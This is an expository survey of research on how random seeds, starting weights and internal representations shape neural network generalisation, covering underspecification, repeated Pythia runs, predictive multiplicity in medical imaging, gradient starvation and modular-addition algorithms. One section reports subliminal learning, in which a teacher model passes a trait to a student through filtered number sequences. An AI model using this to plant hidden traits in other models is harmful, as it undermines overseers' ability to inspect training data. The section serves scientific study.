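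## How much depends on the starting weights and the order of the data

To judge how much the choice of optimiser matters, one needs to know how often two runs with the same optimiser disagree when only the random seed changes. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data, and may also determine which units dropout switches off or how each photograph is cropped during training. Researchers measure the seed's effect by training the model several times, changing only the seed, and comparing the predictions.

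Suppose a share $p$ of runs answers "yes" on some case and the rest answer "no". Two runs then disagree with probability

$$2p(1-p).$$

If each run independently predicts "yes" on an example with probability $p$, two runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.18 at $p=0.9$. The majority vote of three runs is "yes" with probability $p^3+3p^2(1-p)=0.972$, so two separate three-run votes disagree only about 5% of the time.

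| Runs answering "yes" | Two single runs disagree | Two votes of three runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 0.06% |
| 90% | 18% | 5% |
| 60% | 48% | 46% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Voting across runs helps most when a large majority of them already agree, and it doesn't help when they are evenly split. The majority's prediction can still be wrong.

Average scores can hide disagreement between runs. If every run gets the same 900 cases right on a 1,000-case test and has an even chance on each of the other 100, most runs will score within half a point of 95%, because lucky and unlucky answers nearly cancel. Two runs will still disagree on about 50 cases.

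The cancelling depends on the 100 uncertain cases being independent. If they all depend on one choice, such as whether the model goes by colour or by shape, a run gets all of them right or all of them wrong, and scores either 100% or 90%. Out-of-distribution tests often consist of such cases. This is why changing the seed barely affected accuracy on familiar bracket strings but could change it by more than 90 points on badly nested ones.

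### The study that named underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a standard model of an epidemic. Its two unknowns are the rate $\beta$ at which infected people pass on the disease and the number of days $D$ they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$. Early data therefore determine this difference but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately.

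For example, $\beta=1.3$ with $D=1$ and $\beta=0.4$ with $D=10$ both give growth of 0.3 per day. But at the peak, about 3% of the population is infected under the first pair and about 40% under the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data by gradient descent, the starting value of $D$ determined the forecast. Some forecasts that fitted the data identically had peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

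In their example from real data, the researchers predicted pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a model can use any one of a cluster and do about equally well. The researchers built 1,000 linear models, each with a different choice of variants, using data from mostly British volunteers. The models performed similarly on other British volunteers, but their performance varied far more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between a model's performance on the two groups was only 0.135, so picking the best model on British data would have helped little in finding one that worked for everyone else.

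"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" tested the effect of small changes to deep networks or their training, such as a different random seed. Fifty ResNet-50 image networks that differed only in their seed scored 75.9% on ImageNet, give or take 0.11 points, but their accuracy varied more on altered images. The paper reports the same pattern in medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

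Later studies support the finding, and on small datasets even the in-distribution scores vary with the seed. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) collected medical imaging results in which the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.2 to 2.4 points on a 100-point scale, and took 1 point as typical. The difference between two methods' scores then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\approx1.4$ points from the seeds alone. If each method is run once and one scores 1 point higher, there is roughly a 24% chance that it is no better on average, however many patients are in the test set. Their estimates come from datasets of a few hundred cases, and they expect less variation on larger ones.

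### Training a language model ten times

Few groups can afford to train a language model repeatedly, so most evidence comes from small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to Pythia, an existing family of models, for a total of ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All were trained on the same 300 billion tokens of English. Runs of the same size differed in their random seed, which changed both the starting weights and how documents were shuffled and packed together.

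Training was largely stable. Models of the same size trained from different seeds had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests. Only two of the 50 runs, both at 410 million parameters, stood out as abnormal, and their loss had spiked during training.

The individual answers were much less stable. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{a-c}{1-c},$$

where $a$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and $c$ is the share on which they would match by chance. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 training steps, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. With four evenly used options, $c$ is 0.25, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer on 62.5% of questions and different answers on the other 37.5%.

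Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked at how this disagreement develops. They took five seeds of each Pythia size and computed the KL divergence between the models' next-token probabilities at different points in training. They found four phases:

| Training steps | Difference between seeds | What the models are learning |
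|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | roughly constant | almost nothing; every token is about equally likely |
| 16–256 | falls sharply | how common each token is, regardless of context |
| 256–2,000 | rises sharply | how to use the preceding text |
| after 2,000 | falls slowly in larger models | how to make better use of long contexts |

In the third phase, the models become less alike even though they all get better at prediction. This can happen because models can improve while making different errors. Suppose four words can come next, with true probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and two models start by giving each word 25%. One moves to 60%, 30%, 5% and 5%, and the other to 60%, 5%, 30% and 5%. Each model's expected log loss falls from 1.39 to 1.08, while the KL divergence between them rises from 0 to 0.45.

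In the last phase, predictions from different seeds converged again faster in larger models, but in the smallest models they ended training about as far apart as they had begun. Predictions were largely similar for frequent words and function words such as "the" and "of", and differed more for nouns, verbs and adjectives. For rare words, they differed more at the end of training than before it. Since rare words and content words carry most of the facts in a sentence, a low average loss is weak evidence that two models will state the same facts.

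Seed effects also persist in somewhat larger models. Allen-Zhu (2025) reports in *Physics of Language Models* that in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, changing the starting weights or the order of the data can shift benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4%. This shift is small compared with the gain from a much larger model, so training can still look stable on a graph of model sizes, but it is as large as many of the improvements that researchers report for new architectures at this scale. This report has no comparable set of repeated runs for the largest current models, though Fehlauer and colleagues' results suggest that such runs would agree more with each other.

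### Does training erase the starting point?

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested whether longer training removes the effect of the starting weights, using a nine-layer image network and small photographs. They varied the scale of the random starting weights by a factor of 25, trained the network from ten random seeds at each scale, and compared average test accuracy.

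With plain SGD and a low learning rate, networks at every scale fitted more than 99.5% of the training images. Their test accuracy, however, ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Extending training to 5,000 passes over the data left this gap almost unchanged. Other settings closed it:

| Training method | Gap with batches of 16 | Gap with batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|
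| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 points | 26.5 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, weight decay 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

With a well-tuned combination of a high learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images, the gap at batch size 128 was 0.0 points and accuracy was 94.2%.

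The earlier problem with one training example shows why time alone may not help. Gradient descent from (2, −1) ended at (3, 1), which is the solution (1, 2) plus the whole of the starting point. The example gives no slope in that direction, so nothing ever removes the leftover (2, −1). Weight decay multiplies it by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. After many steps the share that remains is about

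$$e^{-\lambda\sum_k\eta_k}.$$

If the learning rate and weight decay are both 0.01, 37% of what is left of the starting weights survives 10,000 steps and 0.7% survives 50,000. Das and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on running totals like this one (learning rate times weight decay, summed over the steps), with a different total for each source of regularisation, rather than on the number of passes over the data.

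These results limit what one can conclude from the experiments in which a wide spread of starting weights weakened the preference for simple functions, because that disadvantage can disappear in a well-tuned training recipe. But Das and colleagues compared averages over ten seeds, and individual networks can disagree about many images even when the averages are equal. Training erased the effect of the weights' scale on accuracy, but the particular weights drawn may still have affected the predictions.

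### Learning a trait from numbers

The starting point can even determine what a model learns from a text that seems to have nothing to do with the lesson. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design:

1. Instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. Have it continue thousands of sequences of three-digit numbers.
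3. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a second model, the student, on what is left, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often becomes more likely to answer "cat". In Cloud and colleagues' experiments this happened when teacher and student came from the same base model, and not when they came from different ones. The training text was the same, so the difference lay in the student's starting weights. (For a student, these are the weights of the already trained base model.)

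In a smaller version of the experiment, the teacher and student are image networks with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and a few extra outputs that have no meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits, and its training ignores the extra outputs. The student, which has the same starting weights, is then trained to copy only the teacher's extra outputs, using random noise as input. It recognises digits well above chance, even though it has never seen a digit or a label.

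In the two-weight model, a teacher that starts with weights (0, 0) and learns to answer 5 for the input (1, 2) ends with weights (1, 2). It then answers 1 for the input (1, 0). A student that also starts at (0, 0) and learns only that second answer moves to (1, 0). Its prediction for (1, 2) rises from 0 to 1, closer to the teacher's 5, even though it never trained on that input. A student that starts at (4, 0) and learns the same answer also ends at (1, 0), but its prediction for (1, 2) falls from 4 to 1, making it worse at the teacher's task.

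In general, let $\Delta$ be the change in the teacher's weights and $J$ the matrix that lists how strongly each copied output responds to each weight. If the changes are small and the student shares the teacher's start, copying moves the student's weights in the direction $J^\top J\Delta$. This direction never points away from the teacher's, because

$$\Delta\cdot(J^\top J\Delta)=\|J\Delta\|^2\ge0 .$$

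If the teacher took a single gradient step, $\Delta$ points downhill on the teacher's task, so the student's step also lowers the loss on that task or leaves it unchanged. If the student started from different weights, its gap to the teacher also includes the distance between the two starting points, which is usually much larger than $\Delta$ and unrelated to the trait. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to many training steps, where the strict guarantee is lost but part of the alignment remains. They also found in experiments with digits that a shared start was necessary.

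### How much has to be shared?

Skills can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model trained to count letters answered unrelated instructions. A student from the same base model was trained on those answers and improved at letter counting by 16.8 percentage points. In a different setup, the gain was 32.5 points. A student from another base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

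Language models, however, do not always seem to need a shared start. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used the repeated Pythia runs to separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the data order. They trained many students on number sequences and counted a student as a success if it gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

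| What the teacher and student shared | Successful students | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Chance alone would rarely make more than about 4% of students successful, so some transfer occurred even in the last row, though it was much weaker. In this family, the starting weights mattered more than the order of the data, but models that shared only the starting weights still showed far less transfer than identical models. Neither factor is consistently more important across families. In OLMo, the median gain was 9.6 points for identical models, 2.1 when only the starting weights matched and 3.4 when only the training text did.

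Researchers also have not settled what information the numbers carry. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires shared starting weights, and cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random, matching only how often the teacher used each number. Between 40% and 92% of the transfer survived in Pythia models, and between 5% and 36% in OLMo models.

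Even a student that shares the teacher's base model can easily fail to pick up the trait, depending on how it is trained and prompted. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned students with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank addition to them. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues, however, obtained transfer while training all the weights of a model with 160 million parameters, so the effect is not purely a product of LoRA. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, transfer also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when the question came with the same standard introduction as the training examples, and in 12.9% without it (8.9% before fine-tuning).

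### When the case is a patient

If two models that differ only in their random seed disagree about a patient, the patient's diagnosis could have been different for no medical reason. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when models that perform equally well give conflicting predictions about the same person.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image. For each combination of images and architecture, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, 998 of the 1,000 networks were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the most accurate network in their group.

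A case counted as unstable if the 50 networks did not all agree on it. The share of unstable cases ranged from 1.2% for blood cells to 50% for breast ultrasound, depending on the images and the architecture. Two of those ultrasound networks still agreed on 89.4% of scans on average, because different pairs disagreed about different scans.

The phrase "equally valid" also needs some caution. The ultrasound test set had only 156 scans, too few to distinguish an error rate of 7.1% from one of almost 18%. Lockfisch and colleagues also applied a more sensitive test, which looks at the cases where two networks differ, and found that for one group of abdominal scans, only 12.2% of the networks were indistinguishable from the best one. Some of the conflicting predictions therefore come from networks that are probably worse, though a hospital with a small test set could not tell which.

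Fixing the random seed would make the predictions repeatable but no less arbitrary. George, Needell and Ustun (2025), in *Observational Multiplicity*, point to another source of chance, the training labels. Suppose a bank has lent to ten similar people, each with an 80% chance of repaying. It estimates the next such applicant's chance from the share who repaid, and lends if the estimate is at least 75%. About 32% of the time, seven or fewer of the ten will repay, and the bank will refuse an applicant it should accept, even though no random seed is involved.

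The bank cannot rerun the past, but George and colleagues propose an approximation. They fit a model, use its probabilities to draw new labels for the same people, refit the model, and repeat. The variance of a person's predicted probability across the refitted models shows how much that prediction depends on chance in the labels. The variance tends to be largest for people whose true probability is near one half and who resemble few others in the data. The method relies on the model's own probabilities, so it can mislead if those are wrong.

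### Larger models, ensembles and abstention

Lockfisch and colleagues tested whether a larger network makes predictions more stable by comparing versions of one architecture with 5.3 million and 19.5 million parameters. On retinal scans, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 91.1% and the share of stable cases grew by 9.9 percentage points. On breast ultrasound, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.1% and the share of stable cases grew by 12.8 points. On the other three kinds of image, neither accuracy nor stability changed by more than 0.7 points. Extra capacity seems to improve stability when it makes the network more accurate, and to have little effect otherwise.

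Even where it helped, some patients lost out. The ultrasound figures imply that 34 of the 156 scans became stable and 14 became unstable.

In medical imaging, an ensemble of several networks also varies less from seed to seed than a single network does. In one lymph-node task listed by Sanchez and colleagues, the standard deviation fell from 2.4 points to 0.5. Lockfisch and colleagues used a strict version that gives an answer only if every network agrees and otherwise refers the case to a doctor. This almost rules out contradictory answers but leads to many referrals. If each network has a 90% chance of saying "yes", ten of them all say "yes" only 35% of the time, so the ensemble refers the case the other 65% of the time.

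For one architecture on abdominal scans, two single networks agreed on 95.9% of cases. With ensembles of ten networks, the second ensemble gave the same answer as the first in 97.5% of the cases that the first answered. This figure understates the benefit because it leaves out cases on which the second ensemble abstained. Accuracy on the answered cases generally rose as well. On breast ultrasound, however, the measured stability of ten-member ensembles was lower than that of single networks for two of the four architectures.

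Abstaining when networks disagree cannot catch errors they all make. On chest X-rays, the ensembles became more consistent but still misdiagnosed some patients because all the members made the same mistake. Training with more seeds cannot reveal errors caused by something every run shares, such as a mislabelled training set or the architecture.

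## How internal representations form and steer generalisation

A network's seed affects its predictions through its weights, most of which build its representation. A learner tends to treat a new case like the training cases it encodes similarly, so its representation affects how it generalises.

### Prediction by similarity

Suppose the representation $\phi(x)$ of an input is a list of numbers. The final step multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and a positive total means "yes". As in the linear regression problems above, gradient descent from zero can only add multiples of the training encodings to the weights, so

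$$w=\sum_i c_i\,y_i\,\phi(x_i),\qquad w\cdot\phi(x)=\sum_i c_i\,y_i\,k(x_i,x),\qquad k(x_i,x)=\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x).$$

Here $y_i$ is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and $k$ measures how similar two encodings are. Each training example shifts the prediction toward its own label, and the shift is larger the more the example resembles the new case. $c_i$ depends on the loss. For log loss with weight decay of strength $\lambda$, *Gradient Starvation* (2020) derives weights of this form, with $c_i=(1-p_i)/\lambda$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the trained model gives to the correct label. An example therefore has more influence when the model gives its correct label a lower probability.

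Suppose a child likes a red ball and a red cone but dislikes a blue cube, and two learners have to guess whether she will like a blue ball. Learner A adds 1 to the similarity of two toys if they share a colour and 4 if they share a shape. Learner B does the reverse. For simplicity, every $c_i$ is 1.

| Known toy | Label | Shares with the blue ball | Vote for A | Vote for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
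| Red ball | liked | shape | +4 | +1 |
| Red cone | liked | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Blue cube | disliked | colour | −1 | −4 |
| **Total** | | | **+3: liked** | **−3: disliked** |

Both learners use the same labels and formula and classify the three known toys correctly. They disagree about the blue ball only because they measure similarity differently.

### Keeping the first features or rebuilding them

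In lazy training, a network's features barely change, so its similarity measure stays almost the same. This happens in very wide networks, where a tiny change to each of many weights is enough to fit the data. The output is then almost a linear function of the weights, and the initial slopes of the output with respect to each weight serve as $\phi(x)$. The architecture and starting weights therefore determine which inputs count as similar, and the labels affect only the size of the votes. In rich training, the network builds new features, so the labels also affect which inputs count as similar.

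The model from the optimiser section whose weights had the form $w_i=p_i^2-q_i^2$ can do either. It had one training example, the input (1, 2) with target 5, and every $p$ and $q$ started at the same value. The slopes of its output are $2p_ix_i$ and $-2q_ix_i$, which makes the similarity of two inputs

$$k(x,x')=4\sum_i (p_i^2+q_i^2)\,x_i\,x_i' .$$

At the start, the two input features count equally. If every $p$ and $q$ starts at 10, the second feature's $p$ only has to rise to about 10.05, and the two features still count almost equally when training ends. If every $p$ and $q$ starts at 0.01, the second feature's $p$ rises to about 1.58, and that feature ends up counting about 158 times as much as the first. The two starts led to different fits because of this difference in similarity.

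Practical networks fall somewhere between these extremes. The match between SGD and Bayesian sampling holds best near the lazy end.

### Strong patterns come first

Deep linear networks with small starting weights build features for the strongest patterns first, as noted in the comparison of Muon with gradient descent. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) explained why in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. They assumed that the input features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and they split the correlations between inputs and outputs into separate patterns, each with a strength $s$.

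With one hidden layer, a pattern has to pass through two sets of weights. Call the size of the first $a$ and the second $b$, so that the network's response to the pattern is $u=ab$, which should reach $s$. Under gradient descent with small steps,

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab),$$

where $\tau$ is one over the learning rate. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so learning is very slow while both are small. If the two start equal, with product $u_0$, then

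$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u\,(s-u),\qquad u(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/u_0}.$$

The curve stays flat for a while, climbs quickly, then levels off at $s$. It reaches $s/2$ after a time of $\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln(s/u_0-1)$, which matches the earlier rule that learning time is proportional to $1/s$, apart from the logarithm.

Suppose an animal's shape predicts one output with strength 3 and its colour predicts another with strength 1. With $\tau=1$ and $u_0=0.001$, the shares that the network has learned are:

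| Time | Shape (strength 3) | Colour (strength 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 98% | 5% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% |

A network stopped at time 2 almost ignores colour, while one stopped at time 5 uses both features. Having too few hidden units can have the same effect as stopping early. Saxe and colleagues note that such a network ends up learning only the strongest patterns it has room for. With a single hidden unit, this network would therefore never learn about colour.

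The order comes from the hidden layer. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) notes that without a hidden layer, the time course of learning depends on the correlations among the inputs. Under the assumptions above, both responses would then follow $s(1-e^{-t/\tau})$, and the network would have learned 86% of each by time 2.

Saxe and colleagues also trained a network with S-shaped units on the same kind of task and found similar curves, though they warned that the match probably depends on the problem. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) reports that later experiments found this order in deep nonlinear networks.

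### When one feature blocks another

In the animal example, the network eventually learned both shape and colour because they predicted different outputs. When two features predict the same label, however, learning one can leave almost no error from which to learn the other. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In one experiment, the researchers brightened every photograph of a dog and darkened every photograph of a cat, and their network came to classify the animals by brightness alone.

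With log loss, the gradient from an example is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct label. Suppose a linear model has two features that both match the label in every example. The first is 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no", and the second is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The factor $1-p$ is the same for both weights, so if they start at zero, every gradient step changes them in the ratio 3 to 1. The first weight also multiplies a value three times as large, so the first feature contributes nine times as much to the score.

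When the total score reaches 5, the model assigns 99.3% probability to each training label and the gradient is almost zero. The first feature contributes 4.5 of that score and the second only 0.5, although both are equally predictive in the training data. If a new case has only the second feature, the model assigns 62% probability to the label. A model trained on the second feature alone until its score reached 5 would assign 99.3%.

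*Gradient Starvation* turns this into a definition. If $z_2^*$ is the trained model's response to the second feature and $s_1$ is the strength of the first, then the first starves the second when

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)}<0 ,$$

that is, when strengthening the first feature lowers the final response to the second. The researchers proved that this happens in linearised (lazy) networks trained with log loss on two classes, if the two features are coupled and the first is stronger. Starvation therefore doesn't require the network to build new features.

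They also trained a network with 500 hidden units on two curved clusters of points. When a straight line could not separate the clusters, the network used both coordinates. When they shifted the points just enough for the horizontal coordinate to separate the clusters, the network used only that coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the training points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and Adam did not change this. Penalising large outputs instead of large weights did, by holding back the response to the horizontal coordinate and letting the response to the vertical one grow.

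Starvation can protect a network from overfitting by making it ignore weaker features, as long as the dominant feature is just as reliable in new cases. It does harm when the dominant feature stops predicting the label, as brightness would for ordinary photographs of cats and dogs.

### 278 maps of the same world

The order of learning can explain why networks trained in the same way tend to favour the same features, but not why two networks with the same architecture, data and optimiser can form different representations. Studying this requires a way to change the representation directly and many runs that differ only in their seed.

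Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, did both in a small artificial world of 5,175 cities, each with a position on a flat map. They trained six-layer transformers on short statements about the cities, such as the distance between two of them, covering seven geometric tasks. Each city appeared only as a code like "p_6400", without its coordinates, so a network had to work out the map from the relations between cities.

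They trained 278 of these networks from different seeds, then fine-tuned each one on a new task. Given four cities, the network had to state the angle between the line joining the first two and the line joining the last two. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The generalisation test mixed cities from the two regions, and answers within 10 degrees counted as correct.

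After the first stage, the losses of all 278 networks were within a 5% band. After fine-tuning, their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Guessing gives 6%, and always giving the most common angle gives 10%. Yang and Park counted only scores above 20.5% as generalisation, which 62 networks reached. Only 15 scored 30% or more. Most of the networks still did well on new questions within a single region, where the median accuracy was 89%.

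The initial loss did not predict well which networks would do well. Of the 27 networks with the lowest losses, only 2 were among the best 15. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the networks from the earlier point where each one's loss had first reached the same value. Accuracy still ranged from 8% to 45%, and mostly the same networks did well.

The fine-tuning seed mattered less than the original network. When they fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen networks ten times each, differences between the original networks accounted for 74% of the variance in accuracy. They also trained networks with every combination of ten sets of starting weights and ten data orders. The weights and data order from a successful run did not reliably do well in other combinations, so the run's success seems to have depended on the two together.

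### Changing the representation directly

These results show that something from the first stage of training affects later generalisation, but not that it is the representation. To test that, Yang and Park first supplied the map themselves. They converted each city's true coordinates into a vector and added it to the network's internal state wherever the city appeared, during both stages of training. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%. When they shuffled the coordinates, so that each city had a consistent but wrong position, accuracy stayed at 17%. The gain therefore came from the correct geometry and not from giving each city a distinct label. (These networks used a separate version of the setup, so their scores are comparable only with one another.)

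The second test copied a representation from one network to another. Yang and Park took a network that had generalised well and continued training a poor one with an extra loss,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{copy}}=\big\|h_5(x;\theta)-h_5(x;\theta_{\text{good}})\big\|^2 ,$$

where $h_5$ is the network's internal state after the fifth of its six layers. This first used ordinary statements about cities, with no angle questions. They then fine-tuned the poor network on the angle task and kept the extra loss on. For comparison, they trained the same poor networks to match the good network's outputs, meaning its probabilities for the next character.

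They also tried this on a network whose original training data never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. The network had learned a separate map of each region, with no direct information about how the two maps fitted together.

| Intervention | Poor run 1 | Poor run 2 | Run with separate maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 7% | 8% |
| Copy the good run's outputs | 7% | 7% | 8% |
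| Copy the good run's representation | 28% | 27% | 32% |

Copying the good network's outputs raised the poor networks' agreement with it on the most likely next character from 81% to 83 or 84%, but did not improve their generalisation. Giving the output loss five times the weight raised accuracy only to 11% and 10%. This fits the results on subliminal learning, in which one model picked up much less from another's outputs when the two had different starting weights.

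After the first stage, Yang and Park trained networks with separate maps on the missing statements that link the two regions. None of the 25 runs then passed the 20.5% mark. The networks didn't merge their maps, even though they had the information needed to do so. The order in which a learner receives its examples can therefore limit what it later does with them.

The copied representation did not last by itself. When Yang and Park removed the extra loss before fine-tuning, the two poor runs ended at 13% and 10%. Part of the benefit therefore comes from holding the representation in place while the network learns the new task.

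They tested this idea by fine-tuning all 278 networks with a loss that slowed changes to each network's representation. Accuracy within a single region, which had been high for most networks, now ranged from 10% to 86% and correlated more closely with accuracy on mixed questions. The networks with poor representations had apparently been fitting the angle task by reshaping their maps, whereas those with good representations could learn it with little change to their existing features.

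In one experiment, 274 of the networks each served in turn as the source for the same poor run. The gain correlated at 0.70 with how well the source itself generalised under this restricted fine-tuning. In a shorter experiment with 29 sources, the gain did not correlate with how well the sources generalised under ordinary fine-tuning.

### How far the result extends

Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with language models, using the Pythia runs that differ only in their seed. They invented 400 people, 60 cities and 20 countries. The fine-tuning text stated which city each person lived in and which country each city was in, but it included the question "in which country does X live?" for only 240 people. They tested the models on that question for the other 160, so a model had to combine two facts it had learned separately.

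Copying the representation of a strong seed raised the weakest model with 160 million parameters from 22% to 40%. A control that held the weak model close to its own original representation reached 26%. Copying worked at the tenth of the model's 12 layers but not at the second. In models with 410 million parameters, copying the representation at one of two late layers raised one weak seed from 28% to between 47% and 56%, and another from 37% to between 48% and 55%. In 22 of 24 combinations of model, layer and strength, every run with a copied representation beat every control run. Copying outputs again brought little or no gain, although the models came to agree on 92 to 96% of next tokens.

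These gains depend on the settings. In an earlier trial with shallower layers and a stronger copying loss, the method did no better than the control, and Yang and Park changed both settings after seeing this result. They always reported each model's best accuracy on the test questions during fine-tuning, which inflates the scores in every condition. They chose one of the "strong" seeds for the 410-million-parameter model because of its score under restricted fine-tuning, but it had scored only 30% under ordinary fine-tuning, near the bottom of its group.

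The study is a preprint, and its main evidence comes from small transformers in one synthetic world. Within that world, the evidence is strong that representation affects generalisation, because changing the representation changed the result and the controls had no such effect. But copying raised the poor runs only to about 28%, far below the 90% that true coordinates gave in the separate setup, so it transferred only part of the benefit of a good map.

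Yang and Park also did not find out what makes a representation good. Simple measures of its geometry, such as effective rank, hardly correlated with generalisation. They predicted generalisation better by testing whether a linear formula could compute the answer to an angle question from the network's state before any fine-tuning. The top tenth of networks on this test included 7 of the 15 that generalised best. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) describes the same difficulty more generally and cites a case in which no existing measure of the representations could predict how models behaved.

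### Same sums, different methods

The networks in the city experiment agreed on most of their original task but differed on a new one. Two networks can also give the same answer for every possible input to a task and still compute it differently. Researchers have studied this with modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1.

Networks that learn modular addition often arrange the numbers in a circle, which *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls a robust regularity across studies. With $n$ numbers, the network encodes each number $a$ as the point $(\cos\omega a,\sin\omega a)$, where $\omega$ is a multiple of $2\pi/n$. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described two ways of using this circle to add.

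The Clock method adds the two angles. On a clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, which makes 390°, or 30°, the position of 1. To add angles, the network has to multiply coordinates, for example

$$\cos\omega a\cos\omega b-\sin\omega a\sin\omega b=\cos\omega(a+b).$$

The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. The midpoint's direction from the centre is either the average of the two angles or opposite it. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the angle of the sum in both cases, because opposite directions differ by 180° and doubling turns that difference into a full turn. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies at 15°, and doubling gives 30°. Doubling needs only absolute values, since $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and a network can build absolute values from ReLU units without multiplying its inputs.

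The two methods give a possible answer $c$ these scores:

$$\text{Clock: }\cos\omega(a+b-c),\qquad \text{Pizza: }\Big|\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\omega(a+b-c).$$

Both scores are highest at the correct answer, but the extra factor makes Pizza's answer less certain when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. The factor is 0.97 for 6 + 7 and 0.26 for 10 + 3. For numbers directly opposite each other, such as 4 and 10, the midpoint is the centre of the circle, so the factor is zero and the method cannot find the answer. Networks solve this by using several circles on which the numbers come in different orders, so a pair that is opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

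Zhong and colleagues trained two types of transformer to add modulo 59, and both reached 100% accuracy. One had ordinary attention and seemed to use the Clock method. The other had constant attention, which makes multiplying hard, and seemed to use Pizza. When the researchers kept only the three main circles, the Clock network still got every sum right, while the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%. With a single circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and its errors depended on the difference between the two numbers, as the Pizza formula predicts. The intact networks gave the same answers to all 3,481 sums, so comparing those answers could not have revealed that the networks worked differently.

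In further runs, the researchers varied the strength of attention and the width of the network. Networks with stronger attention were more likely to use Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched to it. Many networks used neither method. By the researchers' strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and some of the others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves.

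### Are they really different?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of one general method rather than separate algorithms. They relate this method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In a similar but approximate way, each group of neurons in the network narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network outputs the number with the strongest combined support from the groups.

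Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the signals entering the first layer of neurons after attention formed the same flat disc, the shape expected from the Pizza method. The same was true of many other networks they trained, with and without ordinary attention. They conclude that the Clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

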